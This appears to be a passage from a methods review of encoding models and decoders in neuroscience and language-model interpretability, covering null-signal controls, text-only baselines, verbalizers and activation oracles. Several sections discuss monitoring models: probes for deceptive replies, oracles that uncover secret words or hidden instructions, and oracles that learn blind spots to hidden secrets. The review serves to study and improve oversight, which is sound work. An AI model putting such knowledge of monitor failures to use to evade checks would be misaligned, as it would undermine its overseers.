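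With few recordings, adding B to A may lower the held-out score through overfitting and make B's unique part negative. Feghhi and colleagues therefore excluded a feature set from a voxel's model if it hurt that voxel's predictions. They also used banded ridge regression, which gives each feature set its own penalty. A single shared penalty puts a small feature set at a disadvantage next to a large one. For example, suppose the best penalty for a language model's 1,600 activation values is α = 1,600, and there are 400 training sentences. Under that penalty, a standardised feature that is uncorrelated with the others keeps only 400/(400 + 1,600), or a fifth, of its unpenalised weight. If that feature is sentence length, the analysis will greatly underrate it.

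### Why a decoder's weights are not a map

The weights of a single decoder don't reliably show which voxels are informative. In the noise-cancelling example from the start, the best decoder gives a weight of 1 to the voxel that records s + n and −1 to the voxel that records only n, the noise. Informative voxels can also have a weight of zero. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe two voxels with the same signal, where a decoder fitted to have few non-zero weights may arbitrarily use one and leave the other at zero.

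In 2014, Haufe and others published a way to correct a decoder's weights. For each voxel, they divide the covariance between its activity and the decoder's output by the variance of the output. In the example, the output is (s + n) − n = s. The first voxel's covariance with s equals the variance of s, so its corrected weight is 1. The second voxel's covariance with s is zero if signal and noise are independent, so its corrected weight is 0. The correction turns the decoder into an encoding model that predicts each voxel's activity from the decoder's output.

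The formula applies unchanged to a probe, with 4,096 activation values in place of the voxels. It shows which activation values vary with the probe's output, but not whether the probe detects the property it is named after. If a "formality" probe actually detects word length, the corrected map will show word length.

The weights of an encoding model must be interpreted with similar care. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a voxel that responds only to faces, for which a regression may put large weights on other descriptors that together track the presence of faces. Their simplest advice is to interpret the prediction accuracy of whole models rather than the individual weights.

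### Simple rivals to language models

The comparison matters most in the debate over whether language models resemble the brain. Several studies have found that even untrained language models predict brain activity well above chance, which some researchers took as a sign that the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, is naturally brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues tested a simpler explanation on the recordings of people reading short passages, describing each sentence only by its length and position in the passage. These two features accounted for 98.4% of what an untrained GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 100% in the other.

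They also worked out how a random network can contain this information. An operation in its first layer turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average, which shifts every token's vector in a consistent way. When researchers add up the vectors of a sentence, the shift grows with the number of tokens. The network also adds a vector for each position in the text, so sentences at the same point in a passage have similar sums.

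For the trained GPT2-XL, the researchers added richer features step by step. The table shows what share of the variation explained by GPT2-XL each combination accounted for when whole passages were held out.

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| The above, plus a fixed vector for each content word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| The above, plus separate vectors for a word's different senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
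| The above, plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The fixed vectors are the same wherever a word occurs, so most of GPT2-XL's success did not require processing words in context. The researchers had first replaced pronouns with the nouns they stood for, but the result held without this step when they used GloVe, an older set of word vectors.

These percentages count everything the simple features share with the language model as explained by the simple features. In the earlier example, if A is the language model and B the simple features, B accounts for 1 − 0.10/0.40 = 75% of what A explains. By the same formula, A accounts for 86% of what B explains. Preferring the simple features is therefore a judgement in favour of the simpler explanation, which is reasonable here because explaining why brain activity varies with sentence length doesn't require a theory of language.

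Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalysed the three datasets from the earlier study with 45 models, a much wider range than before. Position, word rate (the number of words per measurement) and GloVe accounted for over 85% of what GPT2-XL explained in the passage data. Adding GPT2-XL to these features significantly improved the predictions for only about 3.4% of voxels. In recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, word position alone accounted for over 80% of what GPT2-XL explained. The figure for people listening to stories was nearly 100%, but it means little because GPT2-XL explained almost nothing in that dataset.

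They also found that the way researchers combine activations can affect which model performs better. An fMRI measurement covers many tokens, and a common shortcut is to use only the last token's activation. With this shortcut, models that process text from left to right significantly outperformed models that process it in both directions in 51.1% of comparisons. With the sum or average over all tokens, the figure was below 10%.

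Word position can be more than a nuisance variable. In the electrode data, activity at many sites rises over the course of a sentence, and earlier research had linked this rise to how people build the sentence's meaning. A feature that counts words would predict the rise without explaining it. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the brain responds to position itself, to linguistic content that changes with position, or to both.

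### A stricter test and its costs

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) proposes a series of tests called L-PACT. A language model must predict held-out recordings better than both a baseline of nuisance features and the best of eight further controls, which include time-shifted activations and random features with the same number of dimensions. It must also reproduce how activity at one brain site relates to activity at others. Removing a proposed mechanism from the model's features, such as its response to surprising words, must worsen the predictions expected to depend on that mechanism more than it worsens others. Finally, the model's score must be a large enough fraction of a ceiling based on how well brain recordings predict one another.

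Jia applied the tests to six language models and three datasets recorded with electrodes or MEG. None of the 146 combinations of model, dataset, mechanism, brain region and time window passed any stage. Jia also inserted an artificial signal to check that the tests could be passed, and it passed every stage. In one dataset, comparisons of brain activity between sessions passed the test of relations between sites. In a second dataset, the equivalent comparison between people failed that test, so a language model's failure there would reveal little.

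The uniform result is weaker evidence against language models than it looks. Only 35 of 414 comparisons gave a positive correlation between predicted and actual recordings, so in most cases there was no apparent success for a control to explain. The largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Taking the best of eight controls also makes the test hard to pass. If the eight controls are equally good and their scores have independent errors, the best score will exceed their true level by about 1.4 standard deviations on average, so a language model with a real advantage of one standard deviation would usually appear to lose. The errors are probably correlated, which would reduce this effect.

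Some of the controls also contain real information about language. One control restarts the language model's context at every sentence, which should preserve most of what the model computes within a sentence. Jia accepts that the controls can absorb language-related variation and limits the conclusion to the models and data tested.

### The defenders' replies

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase reviewed an earlier version of the paper by Hadidi and colleagues in *Open reviews*. Nastase agreed about the faulty data splits but warned against extending the conclusions to the whole field. The three datasets have ten, five and five participants, and in two of them people read isolated sentences or short, simple passages, which give a language model little context. The analysis also covered only brain areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonsense words. Nastase suggested that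 position and word rate might predict activity unusually well in these areas. Many other studies have controlled for word rate since 2016.

Schrimpf and others reported that models that are better at predicting the next word also predict brain activity better. Hadidi and colleagues found no reliable relationship among models that use context, but Nastase points to two studies with larger datasets that did find one. Caucheteux and King (2022) had data from about 100 people for each of two recording methods, and the other study used five hours of stories per person. Hadidi and colleagues' published paper limits its claims to the three datasets it analyzed and describes the wider evidence as mixed but leaning positive.

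AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, with Schrimpf among the senior researchers, adopted the stricter data splits in *From Language to Cognition* (2025). Holding out whole topics halved the raw scores of trained models on the passage data, and untrained models still reached about half the score of trained ones. The researchers attribute this to how the architecture combines information across tokens, because networks that do so scored higher than networks that use only the last token. Adding a fixed vector for each position also improved the match, which they regard as further support. But the simpler explanation predicts the same improvement, since these vectors give the regression each word's position. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to add position and length to the regression and check whether the untrained network still contributes anything.

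*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) provides evidence harder to attribute to fixed word vectors. It tests whether successive layers of a language model match successive stages of the brain's response to a word. The match improved as the model received more context, up to 1,000 words, whereas a fixed word vector does not change with context. Word predictability alone did not explain the match.

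*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller role for context, based on brain recordings of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Language models predicted brain activity in similar regions in all three languages. Context-dependent vectors explained some variation that fixed vectors did not, but they did not consistently score higher overall. The predicted regions also hardly changed from layer to layer. The researchers conclude that models and brains may share stable information about word meaning without processing it by the same steps.

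*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes language models trained to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting text well. The models became worse at linguistic tasks, especially those involving meaning and grammar, and the paper concludes that resemblance to the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. But brain recordings are related to word meaning, so this training could remove information about word meaning, which would harm performance on those tasks whether or not the model works like a brain.

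The most useful next step would be to run the comparison with simple features on large collections of natural stories. Hadidi and colleagues did not analyse such data, and Feghhi and colleagues acknowledged that the gap between simple and complex features might be much larger in it.

### Predicting activations

An encoding model for activations has the same form, with the activation in place of the voxels. A researcher who suspects that a layer represents formality could proceed as follows:

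1. They save the activations for every token in a large set of documents and hold out whole documents for testing.
2. They predict the activations from the identity of the current token, then add the token's position, the preceding token and the word's grammatical role.
3. They add a label for formality and record how much R² rises on the held-out documents.
4. They repeat step 3 with the formality labels shuffled among documents, to see how large a rise occurs by chance.

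If the simple features reach an R² of 0.500 and adding the formality label raises it to 0.512, formality's unique contribution is 0.012. Activations have almost no measurement noise, so the remaining 0.488 is variation that these features do not predict. In brain recordings, much of that remainder might be noise that no model could predict.

A single label usually explains little of a vector with thousands of values, so a contribution of 0.012 may not be negligible. Suppose the concept is present in a fraction p of the tokens and shifts their activations by a vector d. If V is the total variance of the activations, the label can explain at most p(1 − p)‖d‖²/V. For a fairly large shift, with ‖d‖² equal to a quarter of V, this limit is 6.25% if half the tokens have the concept and about 0.25% if one in a hundred does. A rare concept therefore gets a lower score even if the model represents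 it clearly. Researchers can allow for this by balancing the test texts or comparing the label with others that are equally common.

Shared variation is much easier to remove in studies of language models than in studies of brains. A neuroscientist has a few hours of scanner time and often has to use stimuli in which formal sentences contain longer words. A researcher studying a language model can generate 100,000 short texts in which formality and word length vary independently. If the two features are uncorrelated, they share no variation and the comparison has a clear result. However, the texts may be unlike anything the model normally processes, so the researcher also needs to check the result on ordinary documents.

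### Written explanations as encoding models

An encoding model can also use a sentence in plain English as its features. In 2023, Bills and others at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain each of the 307,200 neurons, or individual units, in GPT2-XL's layers. GPT-4 first received passages marked with the neuron's activation on each token and wrote an explanation, such as "references to movies". A second copy of GPT-4 then received only the explanation and new passages, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers based the explanation's score on the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

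This is an encoding model because it predicts activity from a description of the text. Just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and many of the other explanations were poor. If the score is a correlation, an explanation that scores 0.8 accounts for 64% of the variation in the neuron's activity.

Simulating a unit's activation on every token takes a lot of compute, so later methods only have a language model identify the passages or tokens that activate the unit, as in Heap and colleagues' comparison of trained and random networks. The resulting scores show whether an explanation identifies when a unit is active, but not how much of the variation in activation strength it predicts.

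None of these scores alone measures what an explanation adds beyond a list of words, so single-token latents in random networks could score very well. An encoding comparison would have identified these latents directly. It could compare the explanation's predictions with those from a table of the latent's average activation for each token. If the latent responds only to the word "file", the table would predict its activation almost perfectly, and no explanation could add much.

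SASC (Summarize and Score) connects this work with neuroscience. Singh and others developed it in 2023 to explain any "text module", meaning any function that takes a text and returns a number. The method runs many short phrases through the module and asks a language model to summarise the phrases that produce the highest outputs. The language model then writes new texts that fit the summary and others that do not. The score is the difference between the module's average outputs for the two groups, in standard deviations.

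The researchers applied SASC both to parts of BERT and to encoding models fitted to individual voxels. They explained the fitted models rather than the voxels themselves because they could not play thousands of phrases to a person in a scanner. If a fitted model attributes an effect of sentence length to meaning, the explanation will contain the same error. Some of the same researchers later tested explanations more directly by scanning people while presenting stories generated to match those explanations.

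SASC's score can also be high for an incomplete explanation. A module that responds equally to food, sport and weather will respond more to texts about food than to texts about furniture, so "food" will score well. This explanation would score lower in a simulation on ordinary text, because it would wrongly predict no response to passages about sport and weather. Natural language autoencoders, which a later section examines, go further by predicting the whole activation from a written description.

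### What explained variance leaves out

An overall R² can depend on very few dimensions. Suppose 4,095 of an activation's 4,096 dimensions each have a variance of 1 and the last has a variance of 10,000. A feature set that perfectly predicts only the last dimension will explain 71% of the total variance. Sun and others reported in 2024 that a few activation values in language models can be around 100,000 times larger than the rest, often on the first token of a text. A label for "first token" might therefore explain more variance than a label for any concept.

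Researchers can standardise every dimension so that each counts equally. In the example, the same feature set would then explain 1/4,096 of the variance. Because this gives more weight to dimensions that barely vary and may hardly matter, reporting scores both with and without standardisation is useful. Timkey and van Schijndel found in 2021 that the few dimensions that dominate measures of similarity between activations are often not the ones that matter most to the model's behaviour.

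Richer feature sets also have an unfair advantage because they contain more information, as a list of every letter in a sentence does compared with grammatical labels. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that model size did not reliably predict how well a language model matched the brain once they compared the same number of features from each model. In brain studies, recordings are scarce and a regression with too many features overfits, which partly offsets the advantage. Researchers can collect many more examples of a language model's activations, so overfitting offsets it less there. A fair comparison therefore has to limit both the number of features and the flexibility of the map.

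A good score does not establish that the system uses the model's features. Kriegeskorte and Douglas discuss the mistake of inferring that it does as the "feature fallacy". Suppose a unit's activity is 3A + B, where A is how formal a text is and B is how angry it is. The same activity equals 2(A + B) + (A − B), so a model with the features "formal plus angry" and "formal minus angry" predicts it equally well. A ridge penalty does not show which features the system uses, because the new features are the old ones rotated and rescaled, and with a suitable penalty they give identical predictions.

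Kriegeskorte and Douglas distinguish information from representation. Calling a pattern of activity a representation implies that other parts of the system use it and that it affects behaviour. A feature could account for half the variance at one layer even if later layers don't use it, while a feature that accounts for less than a thousandth of the variance could determine whether the model refuses a request.

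## Separating the activation's content from the decoder's own knowledge

The probes and regressions described so far contain only what they learned from their training data. Many newer decoders also contain a pretrained image generator or language model, which can turn any input, including noise, into a realistic picture or a fluent sentence. A good output may therefore depend very little on the recording. Neuroscientists check for this with a null-signal control, running the trained decoder on noise or shuffled recordings. Verbalizers need this control too, and they need a second one because the researcher already has the text that the target model processed.

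### Pictures from shuffled recordings

*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined two methods that turn fMRI recordings into photorealistic pictures. Both use regression to translate a recording into features of the photograph the person viewed and of its captions. A diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, then generates a picture from those features. On the Natural Scenes Dataset, the generated pictures often captured the subject of the original photograph and sometimes its layout.

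The researchers then tried both methods on Deeprecon, a dataset whose test pictures come from categories that do not occur in the training data. Both methods need captions for training, so the researchers paid for five captions per training picture. The output still looked realistic, but it resembled the originals much less. When participants had looked at simple geometric shapes, the methods produced realistic images that looked nothing like the shapes. An older method that does not use captions worked on both datasets. That method and Deeprecon both came from the laboratory of Kamitani, the paper's senior researcher, so the comparison was not entirely neutral.

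Part of the explanation is that the Natural Scenes Dataset is less varied than it seems. Its captions fall into about 40 clusters, each summed up by a word such as "giraffe" or "tennis", and the test pictures come from the same clusters as the training pictures. A decoder can therefore do well by identifying the cluster and letting the image generator supply the other details. When Shirakawa and colleagues held out one cluster at a time, the regression often identified none of that cluster's pictures correctly.

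The mathematics of regression makes this failure likely. For a new recording, a ridge regression predicts the features

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N,

where y₁ to y_N are the feature vectors of the N training pictures and the weights m depend on the recording. Every prediction is thus a mixture of training features. If the training pictures had only the feature vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the third number would be zero in every prediction, whatever the person was looking at. Shirakawa and colleagues call this "output dimension collapse". In their simulations, a regression trained on few clusters never identified a new one, however much data it had. With enough clusters, it identified new ones as well as familiar ones, and the number it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions.

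The image generator introduces its own errors, which better recordings would not fix. When the researchers gave it the true features of a picture, as if the regression had worked perfectly, it produced an image with a similar meaning but a different appearance.

Their null-signal control examined how researchers choose which reconstructed images to show. One of the two original studies had generated five images for each test picture and kept the one most similar to it. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this after separately shuffling each voxel's responses among the test pictures, which removed any relation between recording and picture. The best of the five images could still look convincing.

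They demonstrated this with examples but did not measure how often it happens. A rough calculation shows how easily such examples arise by chance. If the 40 clusters were equally common and each image fell into one at random, at least one of five images would fall into the right cluster with probability 1 − (39/40)⁵, or about 12%. A test set of 1,000 pictures would provide about 120 apparent successes to choose from.

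### Sentences from noise

*Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar check on decoders that produce text from electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. Jo and colleagues trained each decoder once on EEG recordings of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences, and once on random numbers. They then tested both versions on both kinds of input. The table gives the BLEU-1 scores for a decoder built on the language model BART. BLEU-1 is roughly the percentage of words in the output that also occur in the correct sentence.

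| Trained on | Tested on | Score | Score with teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.69 | 39.31 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.87 | 39.34 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.05 | 39.67 |
| Noise | Noise | 14.22 | 39.69 |

The decoder did no better with EEG than with noise. Teacher forcing, which gives the decoder the correct preceding words at each step instead of its own earlier output, nearly tripled the scores. It is a normal way to train a language model, but during testing it reveals most of the sentence. Without it, the decoders often began with "He was" regardless of the text, and for one film review the output was a sentence about someone's election to the US House of Representatives. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) reports that several well-known systems still rely on teacher forcing during testing because their output is otherwise too poor to evaluate.

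Testing an EEG-trained decoder on noise shows whether its output depends on the recording. Training a decoder on noise shows how high it can score just by learning what the dataset's sentences are like. This second control is useful even when an EEG-trained decoder fails on noise, since it may fail only because the noise is unlike its training data.

Noise can also carry information by accident. In *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed MEG recordings of people listening to stories. They replaced each recording with random noise of the same duration and had a decoder predict the next token of the sentence. The decoder was right 66.3% of the time with noise and 90.6% with real recordings, compared with 0.8% for guessing. Because the noise was as long as the original sentence, the decoder could use its length to identify the sentence.

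When all inputs had the same length, accuracy fell to 1.53% for noise and 5.10% for real recordings, while guessing would give 0.05%. The researchers call the noise result near chance, but it is about 30 times the guessing rate, so some clue may have remained. Even so, accuracy on real recordings was 3.3 times that on noise, up from 1.4 times before.

In a separate test, the researchers used three-second windows and never divided recordings of the same stimulus between the training and test data. The decoder picked the right audio clip for a window of MEG from 1,464 candidates 44% of the time. The recordings therefore contain information about speech, but the original 90.6% was a very poor measure of how much.

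The same audit shows that some measures of text quality give high scores to output unrelated to the stimulus. One common measure uses a language model's vectors to compare the meaning of two texts. The constant output "the the" scored 0.868 on this measure, higher than the roughly 0.84 reported for an earlier MEG decoder.

Researchers can also remove the brain data. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) does this with two controls. The first replaces each MEG window with Gaussian noise that has the same mean and variance as the training data. In the second, the language model searches for the most likely sentence without any brain data, under the same limits on vocabulary and length. This second control shows how much of the score comes from the language model and those limits alone.

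In 2023, Tang and others built a comparison of this kind into a decoder that recovers the gist of stories from fMRI. A language model proposes word sequences, and an encoding model fitted to the participant's brain scores how well each one fits the recording (Huth, 2023, *Reporting Summary*). To measure chance performance, the researchers ran the search with random scores instead of the encoding model's. These null sequences came from the same language model as the decoder's real output, so fluent English alone could not make the real output score higher than them.

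### How much a convincing output is worth

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express the value of a convincing output as a likelihood ratio:

Λ = P(convincing output | target present) / P(convincing output | target absent).

Here "target present" means that the output carries information from the recording about what the researchers want to decode. If the ratio is 1, a convincing output is no evidence that the target is present, because the output would be equally likely without that information.

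In the main example, a genuine decoder has a power of 0.9, meaning it produces a convincing output with that probability. Without any information from the recording, the generator effectively has 50 options, so its output matches the target with probability 1/50, or 0.02. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.02 = 45. Suppose the researchers make 20 independent attempts and keep the best. The probability that at least one matches by luck is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 0.33, so the ratio falls to 0.9/0.33, or about 2.7. This calculation leaves the numerator at 0.9. If the genuine decoder also benefited from the 20 attempts, the numerator would be close to 1, but the ratio would still be only about 3.

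If someone is initially 10% confident that the decoder works, a ratio of 45 raises their confidence to 83%, while a ratio of 2.7 raises it only to 23%. An observer who doesn't know about the discarded attempts and thinks the generator could have drawn any of a million pictures would calculate a ratio of 900,000. Kamitani and Shirakawa call the gap between the perceived and actual evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale, "phantom evidence".

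Realism is a particularly weak criterion by this standard. If 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic, the ratio is 1.06. A better image generator makes both kinds look more realistic, so it doesn't make realism a better test. The same applies to fluency, though a language model's knowledge of English can make a decoder more accurate, as it did for the MEG decoder of typed sentences. That knowledge adds no information about the particular recording.

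The numbers in these examples are illustrative. To measure the denominator for a real decoder, researchers have to run the whole procedure, including any selection of the best outputs, on null signals. They can also limit the selection, as Tang and others did by exploring their method on one participant listening to one story and fixing the analysis before they looked at the other results.

Null signals matter even more when nobody can check the output. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026) reviews attempts to reconstruct pictures that people only imagine. It proposes combining existing null-signal controls into one measure, which has not yet been validated. The measure includes a comparison within the same category, because a decoder might detect that someone is imagining a dog without recovering anything about the particular dog. The review also checked ten studies for ten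 items of good reporting, and none reported all ten in a form that others could fully check.

### Why a language model needs a second control

Reconstructing the input counts as success in brain decoding, but someone studying a language model already has the input and learns nothing new from the reconstruction, as in the canal example. A null-signal control cannot detect this problem, because the reconstruction does depend on the activations.

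Suppose the target model is given the text "The Eiffel Tower is tall", and a researcher wants to know whether it has retrieved the tower's location by layer 15. The verbalizer outputs "Paris" when given the activations from that layer and doesn't when given activations from an unrelated text, so it passes the null-signal control. But it may have decoded only the mention of the Eiffel Tower from the activations and supplied "Paris" from its own pretraining. In this failure, called text inversion, the verbalizer recovers the input text from the activations and answers from that text alone, so it would output "Paris" whether or not the target model had retrieved the location.

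Researchers also need a text-only baseline. They give the input text and the question to a model that does not receive the activations, and compare its answers with the verbalizer's. If this model does equally well, the verbalizer's score is not evidence that the verbalizer reads anything beyond the text.

The null signal also needs to be adapted. A vector of random numbers may be so unlike a real activation that the verbalizer produces nonsense, which would make the control too easy to pass. Activations from another text are a harder test, especially if that text is about the same subject.

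The input text and the target model's weights determine an activation, so a text-only baseline with the same text and weights could in principle compute it. When the baseline matches the verbalizer on a question, the activation may still contain the answer, but the result can't show whether the verbalizer read the answer from the activation or worked it out independently. The clearest tests use a target model that has learned something the baseline and the verbalizer have not.

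Probes need a text-only baseline too. A linear probe has no general knowledge, but activations preserve much of the wording, as the experiments with untrained networks showed. A researcher with a probe for deceptive replies could train a text classifier on the same replies and test it on the same held-out data, and also ask a language model to judge each reply. If the probe reaches an AUC of 0.95 and the best text method reaches 0.94, the probe may still be useful as a monitor that needs little extra compute, because the target model computes the activations anyway. But the result would be very weak evidence that the model represents its own deception in a way that can't be detected from its words.

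The comparison is only fair if the baseline is strong. It should receive everything the target model has read up to that token, since the activation can draw on all of it. Its size should also suit the amount of data, unlike the text classifiers in Braun's simulations, which were too large.

### Verbalizers and invented people

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to two kinds of verbalizer. Patchscopes inserts the activation for a single token into a language model that has had no further training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations and gives it the activations for all the tokens. In the main experiments, the verbalizer and the target model started from the same model, either Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 8B.

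The researchers first used six sets of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, from earlier evaluations of verbalizers. With Llama, a text-only baseline and LIT each answered 64% correctly on average, and Patchscopes answered 38%. With Ministral, the averages were 68% for the baseline, 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes.

To test text inversion directly, they then trained a copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its layer-15 activations. They gave the reconstructed text, which could contain errors, to an ordinary Llama model and asked it the same questions.

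| Question | Original text | LIT | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 82% | 79% | 82% |
| Country a food comes from | 58% | 45% | 59% |
| Position an athlete plays | 59% | 66% | 58% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 76% | 84% | 76% |
| Company that makes a product | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| Constellation a star belongs to | 43% | 41% | 42% |

The reconstructed text was enough to match or beat LIT on four of the six tasks. LIT was better by eight percentage points on each of the other two, which were about athletes. Reconstruction from a single activation matched Patchscopes on about half the tasks and did much worse on the rest. These results show that a method limited to text inversion could achieve most of the same scores, though they do not prove that verbalizers work this way.

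To test whether verbalizers can report information that is not in the text, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a dataset of invented people with six attributes each, such as favourite food and country of origin. They fine-tuned the target model on biographies and interviews of these people, then gave it prompts that named a person and asked the verbalizer about that person's attributes. The verbalizer had never seen the biographies, so it should have been able to get the right answer only from the target model.

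In the first version of the dataset, the attributes fit stereotypes suggested by the names. LIT's accuracy on countries was 72%, compared with 36% for the text-only baseline. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. Its answers for the model trained on the shuffled data matched the original, stereotypical attributes more often than the attributes that model had learned. LIT's answers were mostly guesses based on the names, so its higher accuracy on the first version was not good evidence that it had decoded what the target model had learned.

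LIT's earlier lead over the text-only baseline may have come from its training to give short answers. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, which penalised the wordier baseline. Beating a text-only baseline is therefore not enough to show that a decoder used the activation's content if the two methods differ in how well they follow the test's format.

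Patchscopes still scored 24% on favourite sports and 27% on board games in the shuffled version, but the scoring here was generous. The researchers inserted the activation at each layer of the verbalizer and counted a success if any output contained the right answer. With few sports and games to choose from, that many attempts will often include the right answer by luck, as can happen when keeping the best of 20 pictures.

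In the third version, both the people and their attributes were invented. LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on all six attributes, although the researchers confirmed by querying the target model that it had learned these facts. This test is very demanding because the verbalizer would have had to produce names of foods and countries it had never encountered. The shuffled version is fairer in this respect because its answers are ordinary words, and LIT scored between 0% and 8% on it.

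In the last experiment, Li and colleagues reversed the roles by training the verbalizer on the invented facts and using an ordinary Llama as the target model, so only the verbalizer had the facts. A faithful verbalizer should have reported nothing about these people. Instead, LIT gave the invented attributes 12% to 45% of the time, and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. Some of this could be guessing. In an enlarged version of the dataset, each attribute had at most ten possible values, so a verbalizer that had learned the list would get about 10% or more right by chance. But guessing would not easily account for LIT's 45% on favourite foods. The simplest explanation is that the verbalizer identified the name from the activations and supplied the attributes from its own training.

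These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and mostly short factual questions. The researchers recommend testing verbalizers on questions where the target model and the verbalizer would give different answers, and do not conclude that verbalizers are useless.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to make verbalizers more general by training them on a wider range of tasks. Each of their activation oracles is a copy of the target model, fine-tuned on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model has received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the tokens just before or after the ones whose activations it receives. For each activation v, the researchers change the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token to

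h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The inserted vector keeps the direction of v but has the length of h. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took about 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

Predicting the preceding tokens trains the oracles in text inversion, which could have made the problem worse. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested the oracles on facts that were absent from the prompts and that copies of the target model had learned through fine-tuning. They had trained the oracles only on activations from the original model.

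On their own version of PersonaQA with shuffled attributes, the oracles for three openly available models named the right attribute about 14% of the time, versus about 5% for the same models without oracle training. An attribute value often belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so guessing would be right roughly 3% to 5% of the time. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, although simpler training worked about as well for that model. These scores are low but clearly above zero on a test that text inversion alone can't solve.

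The fine-tuned models' own knowledge also depended on the question format. They answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than guessing on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. The activations for a name may therefore contain little that an oracle could read.

In a secret-word test like the one described earlier, the oracle identified the word 21% of the time, while the best earlier interpretability method managed 4%. On a task with hidden instructions, the margin was smaller, 59% against 52%. Methods that only prompt the model and read its replies matched or beat the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tasks. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the oracle could detect when a model had made something up, but simple prompting also did this well.

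### Questions that resist text inversion

The conversational questions in the oracles' training data came from an earlier dataset, and an oracle could answer many of them by reconstructing the prompt. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, replaced them with questions about a model's reasoning. They prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 to split a reasoning text written by the target model into two parts, then write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first part but might be answerable from its activations. One such question might be whether the model is about to abandon its current approach to a problem.

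They also released AObench, a set of 11 tests meant to be difficult for an oracle that only reconstructs text. On a scale where 0 is chance, the new questions raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.310. Further changes, such as reading several layers at once, brought it to 0.435. The improved oracles gave more specific answers and made up less.

One of the tests checks whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully when it is given activations for the same tokens preceded by different text. An oracle that only recovers the tokens at those positions would fail, but one that reconstructs the earlier text might still pass, so the test rules out only the simplest kind of text inversion.

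How an oracle compares with a text-only baseline can depend on how many tokens' activations it receives. In a test of predicting whether a model is about to revise its reasoning, the baseline was the target model itself, given the full text and asked the same question. An oracle that received only the last token's activation averaged 1.26 out of 5, well below the baseline. With activations from about 20 tokens it matched the baseline, and with 50 it exceeded it, averaging 2.10.

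Bauer and colleagues tested a stronger baseline, a model trained on the oracle's tasks but given the preceding text instead of activations. In one early run, it performed about as well as the oracle. They consider this too uncertain to count as strong evidence, but the comparison is important because both methods receive the same training, whereas the baseline in the first version of PersonaQA did not receive the oracle's training. If the result holds up, an oracle would have no advantage for monitoring a model whose text is available. It could still be used to find which activations contain a piece of information, or to help audit a fine-tuned model that differs from the oracle.

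The researchers also trained oracles on narrow tasks for which they could fit linear probes. The oracles consistently matched the probes but never clearly beat them. Anyone with labelled examples of a single property may therefore do as well with a linear probe, which is much simpler.

### Blind spots

The controls so far guard against reports that do not come from the activations, but an activation reader can also leave out something the activations contain. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, each to keep one of five words secret: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained a new activation oracle on each copy's activations. One might expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" model to become especially good at finding "leaf".

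The opposite happened. For models that were trained only on the secret-word game and would give hints, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time. The rate fell to 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. When a model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" and "moon" oracles each gave a low probability to their own word and a much higher one to the other. With models trained to refuse questions about the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

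Probes could still identify the word from the oracle's own activations far more often than the 20% expected by chance. When the researchers removed the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23, the probability of the right word rose again. They conclude that the oracle still contains the information but has learned not to use it in its answer. A plausible reason is that traces of the word were present in nearly all the training activations, whatever the question was, so the oracle learned to treat them as background.

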